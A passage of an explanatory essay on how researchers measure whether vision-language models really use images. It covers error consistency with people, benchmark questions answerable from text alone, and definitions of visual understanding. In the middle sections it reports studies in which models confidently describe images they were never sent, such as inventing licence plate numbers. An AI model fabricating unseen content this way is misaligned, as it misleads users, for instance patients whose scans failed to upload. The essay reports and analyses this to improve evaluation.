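κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 images right. By chance, they would agree on 82 images, with both right on 81 and both wrong on one. If they are instead both wrong on five, they agree on 90, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means that their errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they always fail on the same images.

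On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.331 between people. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, barely above chance, and between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012, it was slightly higher at 0.080. Between networks it was much higher, averaging about 0.62. The values near zero are good evidence that people and networks work differently, though a high value would not have proved that they work in the same way, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods.

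Klein and colleagues (2025) describe problems with κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers have the same accuracy, κ can be read as the share of answers that one copies from the other. If their accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1, and a model that made no errors would score 0 with everyone. Greater accuracy alone can therefore make a model look less human. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement reported in 2020 to such differences in accuracy.

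The values are also noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the published data, that gap held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

Newer networks' errors are closer to people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 17 kinds of altered picture that people had seen for a fifth of a second. The average κ between people was 0.43. The κ between OpenCLIP and people was 0.28, and the previous record for a model with people was 0.31. On *LAION-C* (2025), a harder benchmark for models trained on pictures from the web, κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

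Wolff and colleagues then blurred the pictures slightly before giving them to OpenCLIP, without retraining it. Its κ rose to 0.37. Its preference for shape over texture rose from 0.60 to 0.96 and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, both matching the human figures. The best amount of blur removed about as much detail as the human eye and early visual system lose in such a short glimpse. A good part of the difference in errors therefore came from fine detail that the network received and people did not, as expected from Firestone's argument about unequal input. The models that followed DecoyBench's thin outlines may have relied on the same kind of detail.

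Athreya and Malladi (2026) report the most recent figures in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They compared the errors of 45 models with those of ten people on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, with 16 possible answers. The table shows some of the results.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
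| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Two of those four were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Newer models did not consistently score higher, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it made errors on the same silhouettes as people. The test used only 80 images, so the order of the models in the table could easily change with another set.

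People also differ considerably from one another. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the values ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Every model in the table falls within that range, including ResNet-50, whose errors on this task were about as typical as those of the least typical person. However, silhouettes favor the models because they have no texture or fine detail to mislead a network. Networks had also come closest to people on silhouettes in the 2020 study.

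### Checks for a fair comparison

The results above depend heavily on viewing time, answer options and the choice of images. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, give advice for designing such studies:

1. Isolate the property in question, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the conditions as equal as possible.
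3. Don't assume that a method that works is the only one that would.
4. Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and images.
5. Watch for human bias in choosing the test and reading the result.

They illustrate the last two with a task that seems to need a view of the whole picture. People and a ResNet-50 had to tell whether an outline made of straight lines was closed or had a gap. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell to about chance in several cases when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, which suggests that it hadn't learned what a closed outline is. They also trained a network that could only use patches 33 pixels wide, and it still scored close to 90%. In the training pictures, a short line with a loose end was enough to identify an open outline.

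Funke and colleagues also showed that a network without feedback signals like those in the brain can learn to judge whether two shapes are the same. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and with 28,000 examples it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles in a standard set, including the same-different ones. Kim and colleagues had found in 2018 that their networks could not learn this task, and some researchers had concluded that it requires feedback signals. Firestone may still have been right that the 2018 networks lacked the ability, but their general type of design was not the reason.

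When trained on only 1,000 examples, the ResNet-50 did worse on the same-different puzzles than on the others. Funke and colleagues don't count this as a difference from people, because people come to the puzzles after a lifetime of comparing shapes. Nobody knows how many examples a person without that experience would need.

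## High scores without looking at the image

A classifier that relies on a lake to recognize a boathouse is still using the photograph. A multimodal model also receives a question, and the wording sometimes reveals the answer. If this happens often, a high score is weak evidence that the model used the image to reach its correct answers. Researchers test for this by asking the same questions without the images, and they call the resulting score image-free accuracy.

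### Questions that give away their answers

The problem goes back to the VQA benchmark of 2015. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of its questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The crowd workers who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures, so they seldom asked about things that weren't there. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions.

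A network that received only the questions scored 48.2% on the whole benchmark. The winner of the 2016 competition, which also received the pictures, scored 60.4%. The network without the pictures reached 80% of the winner's score.

Goyal and colleagues responded by pairing the pictures. For each picture and question, a worker looked through 24 similar pictures for one where the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions, in some cases because suitable pictures are rare, such as photographs of bananas that aren't yellow.

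On the paired pictures the winner's accuracy fell to 54.2%, and Goyal and colleagues took this as confirmation that models had been exploiting the wording. But the question-only network fell slightly further, to 41.4%, so the winner's lead over it hardly changed (12.2 points before, 12.8 after). The pictures helped the winner about as much as before, and its accuracy fell because the questions helped it less. When the researchers retrained both networks on the full paired set, the lead grew to 16.1 points.

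### Descriptions of absent images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied the same problem in much stronger models. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without any image. On average, the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had seen an image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name a celestial object, it described Mars, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon and GPT-4.1 described Saturn. They call such an invented image a mirage.

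The rate depends heavily on the prompt. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90% to 100% for most models. The rate was lower in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces until the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment. Other studies disagree about how common the behaviour is. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models that lacked relevant visual evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that in 82% of about 11,700 responses to medical questions, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini declined to answer because there was no image.

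Even the lower rate would be alarming in a clinic, because a failed upload could lead to a confident diagnosis of melanoma. A detailed description of a picture also doesn't prove that the model looked at one. But a model that invents missing images may still use the images it is given. Measuring how much the images matter requires comparing scores.

### How much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological, two used video, and the sixth was MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concluded that the images had contributed only the remaining 20 to 30%.

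That reading attributes lucky guesses to the text. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get half of them right. If a model scores 65% with the scans and 50% without them, it keeps 77% of its accuracy even though the text didn't help it answer.

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. The first score is 63% of the second. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so random guessing would score 25%. On that basis, the text raised the score 22.9 points above guessing, and the images raised it by more, another 28.1 points.

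Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct the ratio by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

For GPT-5.1 this ratio is 22.9 / 51.0, or 0.45. One way to understand the correction is to suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). By this estimate GPT-5.1 knew about 31% of the answers without images and 68% with them, and 31 is 45% of 68. The estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two options guesses better than chance.

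The correction can change the ratio substantially. Ye and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on two benchmarks. Its raw ratios were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.85, but its corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

The next table shows the correction for the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published counts. MedXpertQA-MM has medical exam questions, and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. Each question in both has five answer options.

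| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
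| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's results contradict this. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA it scored 32.1% and gained 36.7 points. These figures come from a later step of the study and may belong to a separate run. In this small group of models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so the best model also depended most on the images.

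Even the corrected ratios are high for tests of vision. MMMU-Pro should have had the lowest ratio, because Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already removed the questions that text-only models of the time could answer. They had also added answer options, so the 25% assumed for guessing is doubtful. With ten options, guessing would score 10% and GPT-5.1's corrected ratio would be 0.57.

All of these models are older than the strongest public ones of December 2026. *OmniVCBench* (2026) tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 six-option questions about figures from cell biology papers. It scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them. Its corrected ratio is 0.44, close to GPT-5.1's on MMMU-Pro.

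### Models that are told to guess

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling it that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method underestimates how many such questions there are. When they added such an instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy without the images fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction lowered its accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in five.

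They infer that a model told to guess uses only the obvious clues, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also draws on patterns in how the questions were written. If so, the model told to guess performs below its competence, since the same text was available both times. But the instruction to guess also required a written reason for the answer, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image. Under either explanation, a question that passes the guessing test may still be answerable from its text.

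The models probably used some knowledge of the benchmarks themselves. Including the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when it was tested without images. Asadi told Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, that any benchmark will become vulnerable over time, because its questions may enter the training data once they are online.

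### A text-only model on chest X-rays

A model can score high on an image benchmark by using patterns in the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

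GPT-4o wrote the questions in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. Nearly three quarters of the questions ask which finding is present or which is absent. A language model that writes hundreds of thousands of questions is likely to repeat patterns, for example in which conditions it offers as wrong answers, and another language model can learn them. Pal and colleagues checked that the questions needed specialist knowledge and could not be answered by a simple internet search, but neither check would catch patterns of this kind.

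The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. The human readers in Pal and colleagues' study were three radiology residents (doctors still in training), who read 200 cases, and the best of them scored 77.3%. They had not practised on 100,000 questions by the same writer, and such practice may well let a test-taker outscore someone who knows more.

The result still counts against ReXVQA. Pal and colleagues had presented a multimodal model's score of 83.8%, above the best resident's, as a milestone in reading X-rays. If a system with no access to X-rays can also beat the residents, beating them on this test isn't evidence that a model can read X-rays. The multimodal model may have used the X-rays throughout, but we can't tell from its score.

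### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then drop each question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions with images. Cleaning with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

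The rule removes many sound questions because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among four options, they would all miss a question with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the rule would remove 58% of a benchmark with no flawed questions. With ten such models it would remove 94%. The rule removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. Suppose the three models could work out the same 30% of answers from the text, which is about what their image-free scores imply, and guessed independently on the rest. The rule would then remove 70% of the questions, and lucky guesses would account for 40 of those 70 percentage points.

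Luck probably played a smaller part than that, because models don't guess independently. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, compared three other models and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, against 26 to 27% expected by chance. Models with the same biases also guess correctly on the same questions, so together they remove fewer questions by luck than independent models would.

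Scores mostly fell after the cleaning. Gemini 3 Pro went from 81.0% to 72.8% on MMMU-Pro, from 77.8% to 52.3% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 68.8% to 23.2% on MicroVQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68% on MMMU-Pro but dropped by 27 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 41 on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues treat the cleaned scores as a fairer way to compare models' vision but warn against reading them as absolute measures.

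The cleaning would lower the score of even a model that examined every image, because it removes questions the model could have answered from the text, which are among its easiest. This effect can be estimated from the share of answers that GPT-5.1 seems to have known without images. The third column below assumes that GPT-5.1 also got all of those right with images, and that it made a new guess wherever it had to guess. The fourth assumes instead that it repeated the guess it had made without the image, which is wrong on every remaining question because the cleaning removed those where it was right.

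| GPT-5.1, with images | Before cleaning | Expected, fresh guesses | Expected, repeated guesses | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 65% | 54% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 51% | 39% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 45% | 32% | 15.4% |

Selection can explain the whole fall on MMMU-Pro and, if GPT-5.1 tended to repeat its guesses, the fall on MedXpertQA-MM. It doesn't explain the fall on MicroVQA, where the final score is below the 20% that random guessing would score. The estimate doesn't account for the fact that questions the other two models could guess were probably easier for GPT-5.1 too, so the 240 remaining questions may be unusually hard or have wrong answers in the key. It is also possible that the microscope images rarely changed GPT-5.1's answers.

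The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro also provides the study's best evidence that models do use the images. On its 428 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with images and zero without them, because the cleaning had removed every question it answered correctly without the image. Guessing again would have scored about 25%, so the image must have supplied the answer to roughly half of the questions or more.

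Asadi and colleagues also report that the cleaning changed the models' ranking on two benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, and their cleaned scores differ by 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 on MedXpertQA-MM. Each score is based on about 500 questions and has a margin of error of around four points, so either swap could be due to chance.

A filter can avoid most removals caused by lucky guesses if it asks each question more than once. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes such a filter for legal multiple-choice questions. A model attempts each question eight times with the answer options shuffled, and the filter rejects the question only if the model answers correctly five or more times. Random guessing among four options would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions, whereas a single guess would be correct on 25%. The filter also uses one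 model to select questions and different ones to report scores, so no model is scored on questions that were kept because it happened to guess them wrong.

### Larger audits

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models from different companies answer each of 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks eight times, using only the text. They removed a question if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7% of the questions. Luck is a much smaller problem here, but a model may still make the same wild guess eight times. If all five did so independently on a four-option question, at least three would be right about 10% of the time, enough to remove the question.

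The text helped more on some benchmarks than on others. On AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, the five models averaged 66.7% without the diagrams. Yuan and colleagues applied two further filters, which removed questions that nearly every model got right and questions with faulty answers. They kept 15.7% of MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and 96% of ZeroBench, a deliberately hard visual test.

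The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points between the full pool and the final 7,262 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 77.3% to 65.2% and GPT-5 from 70.0% to 49.8%. Not all of this drop reflects shortcuts, because the second filter removed easy questions whether or not they needed the image. Text-answerable questions had raised every model's score, but the ranking barely changed (the two orders had a correlation of 0.98), so the full pool still gave a good idea of which model was best.

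The third filter also matters for B-Clean. Of the 695 questions that none of 12 models answered correctly, 27.8% were defective. A question with a wrong answer in the key usually survives B-Clean because a well-informed model will be marked wrong with or without the image. As the cleaning removes more good questions, bad ones make up a larger share of the remainder.

Careful construction seems to help. MMStar is a benchmark of 1,500 questions whose designers tried to include only those that need the image. Degtiarev and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their three models was the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions. They then shuffled the image-free results among the questions to see how often such ties would occur by chance, and got 17.0%. The excess over chance was therefore about three percentage points, mostly in mathematics and science. All three models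 were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 tied questions, and all three were right without it on only 26.

A model can also use one image and ignore others. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that supply several images at once. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. That 3.0% is far below the 40.7% from MMGist, partly because the text of questions that compare pictures reveals less about the answer, and partly because the two studies used different tests. Cho and colleagues asked two models and a human adjudicator whether the text was enough to answer the question, while Yuan and colleagues counted any question that models usually got right without the image.

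Withholding every image would never have exposed these questions, because the model does need to see something. Cho and colleagues therefore turned all the images but one grey and measured

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

The median score across 23 open models was 0.78 on the removed questions and 0.18 on the kept ones. Even on the kept questions, models often answered from a single image. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown all the images and answered wrongly, 75% of the time its answer matched one it had given from a single image. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched 49% of the time.

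Some of the newest models answered 400 hard questions from the kept set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. Cho and colleagues had chosen the questions because open models failed them, so we can't infer much from these scores about how often the newest models make mistakes on ordinary sets of images. But these three models did answer most of the questions correctly, even though neither the text nor one image is enough to answer them.

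### What withholding the image cannot show

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus took the Mirage study as further evidence that these models don't understand the visual world, and concluded that jobs such as architect and film editor are probably safe until new techniques arrive. In the study itself, Asadi and colleagues claim only that the usual tests often can't show whether models used the images, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models never do.

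A model may use the image to answer a question even if it could have answered correctly without it. Most people could say what colour a banana is with their eyes shut, but when shown one, they may still answer by looking. Similarly, GPT-5.1's 829 correct answers without images show what is possible from the text alone, but not how it answered those questions when it had the images.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to detect whether a model used an image by comparing its responses to the same question with and without the image. If the responses are alike, it labels the one given with the image mirage-like. It treats this label as a proxy, because a response alone doesn't reveal whether the model used the image. But the responses will also be alike when the model used the image and the image confirmed what the text suggested. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), linear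 probes of two models' internal activations recovered the label with 57 to 75% accuracy.

Comparing scores with and without images can also overstate how much the images matter. A model that refuses to answer without an image scores zero, even if it could have worked out the answer. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions when the images were missing. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) reports that real images improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 65.6 points over no image, but by only 15.6 points over a plain grey one. GPT-4o hardly ever replied in the required format without an image, but it usually did with the grey one.

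A drop in accuracy without images also doesn't show that a model learned its skill from images. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. They trained one copy with the diagrams and another with grey rectangles in their place. Training raised the first copy's score on a test with real diagrams by 23.8 points and the second's by 12.5. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the copy trained on grey rectangles gained 78% as much as the other. The gains almost vanished when the test diagrams were removed. At least half of the improvement was therefore possible without seeing any diagrams in training, but someone who only removed the images at test time would have concluded that training had improved the models' visual perception.

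### Changing the image

A better test still gives the model an image but changes what it shows. Ye and colleagues drew pairs of charts with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in one chart and at (6, −1) in the other, so a model that ignores the charts can't answer the same question correctly for both. Goyal and colleagues paired similar photographs in the same way, but drawn charts can differ in exactly one fact, which similar photographs never do.

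Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the right coordinate on crowded charts 42.5% of the time, and training on such questions raised this to 87.5%. The model scored zero when grey rectangles replaced the test charts, and training on grey rectangles produced almost no improvement. This time the gain did come from using the charts, because the model could not earn the reward any other way.

Points on a chart have no usual position, so prior knowledge can't mislead a model about where they are, but familiar things are harder. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) describes an earlier study, *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, in which Vo and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. The researchers added a leg to two- and four-legged animals and made small changes to well-known logos. Models including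 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give the familiar answer, and their counts became much less accurate.

The models answered wrongly even though they had been asked to count and the extra leg was visible, although a person who only glanced at a five-legged dog might also say "four". This is more direct evidence against the premise than a high image-free score, because the text and the picture support different answers and the model's answer matches the text. The case resembles the apple labelled "iPod", with remembered facts in place of the label. It also has the same limitation, since the model may have detected the extra leg but given more weight to the usual number.

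*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives some support to that explanation. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model from 2025, got none of the altered animals right, but were close to perfect on animals in a companion counting set without the bias. Poor counting alone therefore can't explain their failure on the altered animals, although a model could also do well on the companion set by giving the usual number wherever it was correct. Both results are dated as of December 2026, when much stronger models are in use.

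Extra training on counting the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, whose number of legs varied, raised the two models' accuracy on the altered animals to between 21.8% and 34.6%. The training helped less, and less consistently, with other kinds of altered objects. The models became somewhat better at checking legs but did not learn to check images in general for departures from what is typical.

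## What understanding an image would require

Even if a system uses the image to reach its answers and keeps getting them right on new kinds of image, whether it understands images depends on what understanding is, and there is no universally accepted definition. But we can still test a definition on clear cases. The philosopher Searle (1980) argued from such cases in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He granted that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, but said that he understood English, that he understood no Chinese at all, and that his adding machine understood nothing.

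The text-only language model that outscored radiology residents on questions about chest X-rays clearly didn't understand the X-rays, because it never received any. By contrast, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1963 experiment in which an illusion fooled people looking at a green disc inside a red ring. When the experimenter kept the disc's edge at one place on the retina, the light receptors there tired, the edge vanished, and people saw a single red patch. They were wrong about the disc, but it would be silly to conclude that they don't understand what they see.

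A definition of understanding should include these people and exclude the text-only model. The disputed cases are CLIP, when it classifies the labelled apple as an iPod, and the classifier that mistakes the perturbed panda for a gibbon.

### Reliably right answers

On the simplest view, a system understands images if it reliably answers questions about them correctly. A good argument for this view, which Searle calls the other minds reply, is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should do the same for a computer that behaves just as well. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework of this general kind, which researchers can adapt by choosing the questions, answers and explanations that count.

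Understanding an image could be defined so that a high score on a long and varied test is evidence of it. This definition is too weak, because the text-only model scored high on chest X-rays without seeing them.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give an earlier example from text. One benchmark presents an argument, such as a case for letting felons vote, and asks which of two statements fits it. The language model BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right statement. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for very large models, any test of this type may contain patterns that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding, in which case adding questions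 won't fix the definition.

The definition also can't require a right answer about every picture, because the people who saw a red patch would fail to meet it. Like those people, CLIP and the panda classifier do well on ordinary scenes and badly on specially prepared ones, so a score on ordinary scenes gives no reason to treat the networks differently from the people.

### Answers that follow the content

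A stricter definition looks at what the answers depend on. A system understands a picture if its answer changes when the relevant content changes, and stays the same when only something else does. Let f(x, q) be the system's answer to question q about picture x, and let c(x, q) be whatever in the picture settles the question. For any two pictures x and x′, the definition requires that

f(x, q) = f(x′, q) exactly when c(x, q) = c(x′, q).

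A system can break this rule by changing its answer when the animal has not changed, as happens when the panda image is perturbed. It can also give the same answer when the correct one has changed. When an image showed a dog with an added leg, models from 2025 still tended to answer that it had four.

Bowers and colleagues make the best case for tests like these. They call for controlled experiments, in which a researcher alters one property of an image and compares the results. They especially want severe tests, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way.

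In one example discussed in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), people learned to recognise simple figures made of connected lines, then saw two kinds of altered figure. In the first kind, one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, which changed very few pixels but altered the relation between the parts. In the second, two lines moved, which changed more pixels but kept every line's relation to the others. People rarely mistook the first kind for the original figure but often mistook the second. Image networks mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on such relations. The paper infers that the networks relied on the parts, which had been enough to predict the right answer in training, and not on how the parts fitted together.

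Another experiment found a similar difference with silhouettes of things such as camels. Networks trained on ImageNet classified the silhouettes fairly well after researchers rearranged their parts, but much worse after researchers roughened their outlines. People showed the opposite pattern. Both experiments used networks from 2021 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the multimodal models of 2026.

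This definition correctly excludes the text-only model, whose answer to a question would stay the same if one patient's X-ray replaced another's. CLIP fails when the question is which fruit is in the picture, because the label changes its answer but not the fruit, and the panda classifier fails too.

If the definition covered every possible change, though, people would fail it too. If the experimenter had swapped the green disc for a blue one while keeping its edge fixed on the retina, people would presumably still have seen red. People also miss large changes to a scene in experiments on change blindness. So the definition has to specify which changes count. People pass when the changes are ordinary ones in lighting, angle and background, and good networks mostly do too. Ordinary networks fail badly on the worst change possible within a tiny limit on its size, but nobody can run the same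 test on people.

### Internal states that produce the answer

The definitions so far ignore what happens inside the system. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Ying and colleagues mention, argued that a system could give humanlike answers without thinking. Ying and colleagues suggest separating the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. One might say that understanding requires something at the middle level, namely internal states that represent the content of the picture and produce the answer.

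In Mitchell and Krakauer's demanding account, human understanding rests on concepts, which are internal models of things and situations, including what causes what. People use these models to make predictions, draw analogies and work out what would have happened if something had been different.

Besides a successful probe, researchers need to change the internal state and check whether the answer changes as expected. CLIP meets half of the requirement on the labelled apple. Experiments that switched off its text-reading parts indicate that it represents the apple but bases its answer on the word on the label. The panda classifier is harder to judge because the best evidence comes from a different network whose early layers researchers had replaced. The text-only model fails because its internal states can depend on a patient's X-ray only through the wording of the question.

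The people looking at the disc had an internal state that wrongly represented a red patch, but that doesn't exclude them, since a representation can be mistaken. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNNs are deep neural networks), a 2023 reply to their critics, Bowers and colleagues again discuss illusions and argue that they come from the same mechanisms that let people identify what is in front of them. The eye has a large blind spot, and light passes through blood vessels before it reaches the receptors, but people notice neither, because the visual system fills in what is missing. It also filled in the disc's surface with red when the disc's edge disappeared.

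Some researchers have suggested that adversarial images are illusions for networks. Bowers and colleagues reply that these errors are nothing like human illusions. Their reply is fair for the images they discuss, which look meaningless to people, but less convincing for the labelled apple. Reading helps CLIP match pictures with their captions, just as filling in helps people see past their blind spots, and both useful mechanisms give wrong answers in unusual conditions. Unlike CLIP, though, a person can correct the report afterwards.

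### Knowledge of the scene's structure

A system might represent the apple, use that representation to answer "apple", and know little else about the picture. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of face recognition software, which can identify a face without understanding that faces are parts of bodies. Bowers and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of AlexNet, who wrote in 2022 that people divide a scene into wholes and parts and keep track of how each part sits within its whole. He thought networks would need a way to represent this to understand images as people do. A fuller definition of understanding would therefore require knowledge of depth, parts, how things are arranged, and what is likely to happen next.

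An October 2026 study of three-dimensional reasoning tested some of this knowledge. A program built objects from 10 to 15 connected cubes and drew each one from two opposite sides. It also made some scenes from boxes, cubes and cylinders. The researchers wrote thirteen kinds of question and tested twelve open models and four commercial ones: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers, aged 16 to 35, each answered one question of every kind.

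The table compares people's accuracy with that of the best model on each task. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common correct answer.

| Task | People | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cubes of every colour | 93.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Name the most common colours | 76.7% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| Count all the cubes | 76.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Count the different colours | 83.3% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
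| Describe how two objects differ | 23.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Say whether the object fits in a container | 73.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Say whether any column exceeds a given height | 63.3% | 90.0% | 77.0% |

Averaged over all thirteen tasks, people scored 70.0% and the strongest single model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. The human figures are rough, since each is based on 30 answers, but that can't explain an 86-point gap on the colour counts. These models are also older than the strongest public ones of December 2026.

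The models did worst when they had to get several facts about the object right together. This pattern does not fit a system with generally poor sight, because the models beat people at two yes-or-no judgements, and models from the same year named black silhouettes more accurately than people did.

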